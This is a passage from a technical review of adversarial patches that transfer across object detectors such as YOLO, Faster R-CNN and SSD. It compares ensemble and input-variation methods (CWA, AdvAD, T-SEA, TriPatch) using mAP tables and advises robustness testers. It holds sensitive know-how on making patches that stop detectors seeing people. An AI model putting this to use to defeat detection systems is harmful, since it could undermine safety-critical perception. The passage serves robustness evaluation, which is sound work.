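| DRAP with input diversity | 83.2% | 56.6% |

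Input diversity added 14 points on the transformer group both with and without DRAP, so varying the inputs still helped when the models were varied too. But none of the attacks closed the gap between the groups. The gap was 27 points for both I-FGSM and the combined attack, and DRAP alone widened it to 38.

### Patches trained on two or three detectors

Plain averaging helps less in tests on detectors. In *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained patches on YOLOv3, on YOLOv5 and on both, using the INRIA pedestrian photographs. They tested the patches on eight detectors, six of which were not used to train any patch. The table gives mAP, with a single average for the four other YOLO detectors.

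| Patch made on | YOLOv3 | YOLOv5 | Four other YOLOs | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 12.4 | 69.2 | 55.1 | 50.8 | 58.1 |
| YOLOv5 | 34.2 | 8.0 | 43.0 | 37.9 | 37.0 |
| Both, losses averaged | 8.1 | 19.2 | 38.8 | 34.4 | 35.0 |
| Both, with CWA | 2.3 | 2.1 | 8.6 | 14.4 | 25.6 |

Averaging the two losses lowered the outside detectors' scores by only 2 to 4 points more than the YOLOv5 patch did, but by 16 to 23 points more than the YOLOv3 patch did. An ensemble should therefore be compared with its best member, because otherwise the benefit of a better surrogate can be mistaken for a benefit of variety.

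The Common Weakness Attack (CWA) made a much larger difference with the same two detectors. Each iteration starts with a small step in the direction that weakens the attack, which favours flat regions of the loss. CWA then takes a small step on each detector in turn, with the gradients scaled to equal length, followed by a larger step along the total displacement. This favours changes on which the detectors' gradients agree.

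However, CWA also damaged YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 more than the patches made for each of them. A patch made for one detector doesn't have to work on another, so some of CWA's advantage must come from better optimisation. Running the same procedure on a single detector would show how much. Both surrogates were YOLO detectors, so the experiment can't show the effect of adding a detector from another family.

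In *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*, Cai, Tan and Asif (2023) found that normalising the weights of the individual models was critical to success on unseen detectors and segmentation models. This supports the suspicion that one detector dominated the unweighted ensembles of Wu and colleagues. Adjusting the weights to suit the target improved the attack further, but the attacker then needs some knowledge of the target.

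Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) combined more varied detectors in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*. Their method, AdvAD, trains a patch on several detectors and adjusts their weights during training. They trained on INRIA and report mAP on COCO. An asterisk marks a detector not used to train the patch.

| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
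|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 58.89 | 46.95 | 56.89 |
| Made on YOLOv5 and SSD | 33.09 | 33.87* | 21.00 |
| Made on Faster R-CNN and SSD | 28.15* | 28.30 | 29.03 |
| Made on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN | 23.61 | 29.27 | 32.08* |
| Made on all three | 22.91 | 29.40 | 30.65 |

Detectors that weren't used to make the patterns scored 13 to 31 points lower with them than with a grey patch, so the patterns transferred to a third design. The three-detector patch had the lowest average score, but it was made using every detector in the test, so its score isn't evidence of better transfer. The study also includes no AdvAD patch made on a single detector, so it is unknown whether the second surrogate helped at all.

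Including a detector in the ensemble didn't always make the patch more effective against that detector. The patch trained on Faster R-CNN and SSD worked better against YOLOv5 than the patch trained on YOLOv5 and SSD. SSD's very low score under the second patch suggests that SSD dominated the training.

Two parts of AdvAD slightly weakened its transfer to SSD, although Zhu and colleagues credit every part with a role in its performance and transferability. SSD is the only detector they tested outside their chosen ensemble of YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and a lower SSD score means the patch transferred better. Removing the classification loss lowered that score by 1.8 points, and removing the smoothness penalty lowered it by 0.2. Removing the adaptive weights raised it by 0.1, and no longer masking parts of the patch during training raised it by 1.0.

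### Variety around a single detector

In *T-SEA*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) used one surrogate but randomly cropped and resized, flipped, rotated and recoloured the training images. They also covered a random square of the patch with grey in 90% of cases, a step called cutout.

ShakeDrop varies the detector by altering its residual blocks, each of which adds a computed term F(z) to its input z. Half the time, ShakeDrop multiplies F(z) by a random number between 0 and 2. This produces many slightly different networks from a single set of weights, so the attack should rely less on exact internal values, though the biases of the architecture should remain.

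Huang and colleagues used each of eight convolutional detectors in turn as the surrogate. Each time, T-SEA lowered the average mAP of the other seven by 14 to 32 points more than AdvPatch, the earlier method it extends. This supports the overfitting explanation, but much of the gain may come from two changes to the training schedule that have little to do with variety. One keeps the learning rate from falling too quickly, and the other makes the patch smaller during training. The table shows the two sources of improvement separately for patches made on YOLOv2. Without a patch, every detector scores 100.

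| Patch | Five other YOLOs | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 78.2 | 61.8 | 72.1 |
| AdvPatch | 34.9 | 39.3 | 41.3 |
| With the new schedule | 12.5 | 29.7 | 23.8 |
| With the new schedule and variation | 5.4 | 16.4 | 20.6 |

Over all seven targets, the new schedule lowered the average score by 19.9 points, and varying the inputs lowered it by another 7.4. Both changes helped inside and outside the YOLO family, but they did not close the gap between architectures. Compared with a grey patch, AdvPatch reduced the score by 55% on the other YOLO detectors and by 40% on Faster R-CNN and SSD. T-SEA reduced it by 93% and 72%, respectively.

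In a separate experiment on YOLOv5, the seven other detectors scored an average of 42.4 with varied images, 39.4 with ShakeDrop, 32.5 with cutout and 19.6 with all three combined. The stated baseline is 48.3, but that row repeats the figures for AdvPatch, so it apparently lacks the new schedule. If the other rows include the schedule, it may explain part or all of the drop from 48.3 to 42.4 with varied images alone.

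A patch can overfit its 614 training photographs as well as the surrogate. Cutout roughly halved YOLOv5's own score on new images, from 13.4 to 6.8, so it helped even when the detector stayed the same. Results on security-camera pictures isolate transfer between models better, because T-SEA left YOLOv5 at 38.7, about the same as AdvPatch, but lowered the average of the other detectors from 34.1 to 19.9.

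Chen and colleagues largely followed the training settings of Huang and colleagues, so their results allow a rough comparison between varying one detector and adding another. On the six detectors not used to train the patches in either experiment, the T-SEA patch trained on YOLOv5 reduced average mAP to 20.1. Averaging losses over YOLOv3 and YOLOv5 reduced it only to 37.4, while CWA, which also used both detectors, reduced it to 12.4. Varying one detector therefore lowered mAP more than adding a second from the same family, unless the attack combined the two detectors well.

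The choice of surrogate mattered at least as much. T-SEA patches made on Faster R-CNN reduced six YOLO detectors to an average score of 8.3, while those made on YOLOv3 reduced the five other YOLO detectors only to 38.4, where a lower score means a stronger attack. An attacker targeting a YOLO detector could therefore do better with a surrogate from outside the YOLO family. Architecture-specific components may still limit transfer, but a detector's family doesn't predict how large they are.

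Yan and colleagues varied the objective instead. TriPatch lowers confidence scores, pushes predicted boxes away from the person and penalises overlap between confident boxes to disrupt NMS. Attacking several parts of the head might help if patches fail because another detector's head compensates. However, the test that removes each loss in turn makes and evaluates patches only on YOLOv5, so it doesn't measure transfer. The study also has no plain-patch control.

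The headings of TriPatch's cross-detector tables conflict with the accompanying text. The INRIA results make more sense as the text describes them, because a detector's own patch is then the most damaging one for five of the eight detectors, compared with only one under the headings. On COCO, the count is six either way. If the text is right, every patch left YOLOv2 below 1.2 on INRIA, while patches made on YOLO detectors left Faster R-CNN between 32 and 44. The target's sensitivity would then explain more of the results than the surrogate's family.

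### Random resizing and padding on detectors

No published study appears to add the random resizing and padding of Xie and colleagues to an attack on object detectors while keeping everything else fixed. Huang and colleagues come closest, but they combine resized crops with three other changes. Zhu and colleagues also use random crops at different scales, but they do not test their patch without the crops. Patches are also a poor setting for this question because the attacker scales each one to the person wearing it, so the same pattern already appears at many sizes during training.

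Results from classifiers don't guarantee that resizing and padding the input would help. Jiang and Chen raised the probability of applying these changes from 0 to 1 while keeping the rest of the attack fixed. On ImageNet, average success on four targets rose by 14.9 points with an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate, but fell by 9.9 points with an adversarially trained surrogate. Resizing had about four times as much effect as shifting the image.

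Jiang and Chen suggest a trade-off as a possible explanation. Resizing moves the gradient away from its value at the original image, by a similar amount for both kinds of surrogate, but it also averages out random variation in the gradient. Ordinary surrogates have plenty of this variation to remove, while adversarially trained ones have little. The effect nearly vanished on CIFAR-100.

Resizing the input could help transfer either more or less with detectors trained on images of many sizes than with ordinary classifiers. Such training might make the gradient change less when an image is resized, which would reduce the benefit of resizing, because there is less variation to remove, but also its harm. In a detector with a feature pyramid, resizing can also move an object to another level of the pyramid or match it to a different anchor. The attack would then have to work against more of the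 head, which might improve transfer. However, the original method enlarges an image by at most 10%, so few objects would change level or anchor.

An experiment could separate these effects by training one detector design with and without varied image sizes. The researcher would attack both versions with ordinary per-image perturbations, varying the probability of resizing the image during the attack, and test the resulting perturbations on targets with the same backbone and with different ones. The attack would have to adjust the correct boxes to match each resized image, or it would optimise a loss for objects in the wrong places.

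### Testing a detector's robustness

A poor transfer result may reflect a weak attack. YOLOv4 still had an mAP of 48.5 against an AdvPatch pattern made on YOLOv2, so it might have seemed fairly robust, but T-SEA lowered it to 5.7 with the same surrogate. A tester should therefore try several surrogates and training methods, and compare each ensemble with both its best single member and a plain patch.

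Results on detectors in the ensemble should be reported separately from results on detectors outside it. Leaving each model family out of the ensemble in turn, as Zheng and colleagues did for classifiers, would show how much success depends on having a similar surrogate. None of the four patch studies in this section tested a detection transformer, so their low scores are not evidence that ensembles or varied inputs would close the gap between YOLO and DETR.

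Testers who use an adversarially trained surrogate should run the attack both with and without random resizing. In one comparison by Jiang and Chen, resizing lowered average attack success from 76.0% to 65.7%, which would make the targets look more robust than they are. Developers who have their detector's weights can also attack it directly, so they don't miss a weakness because the surrogate has a different architecture.
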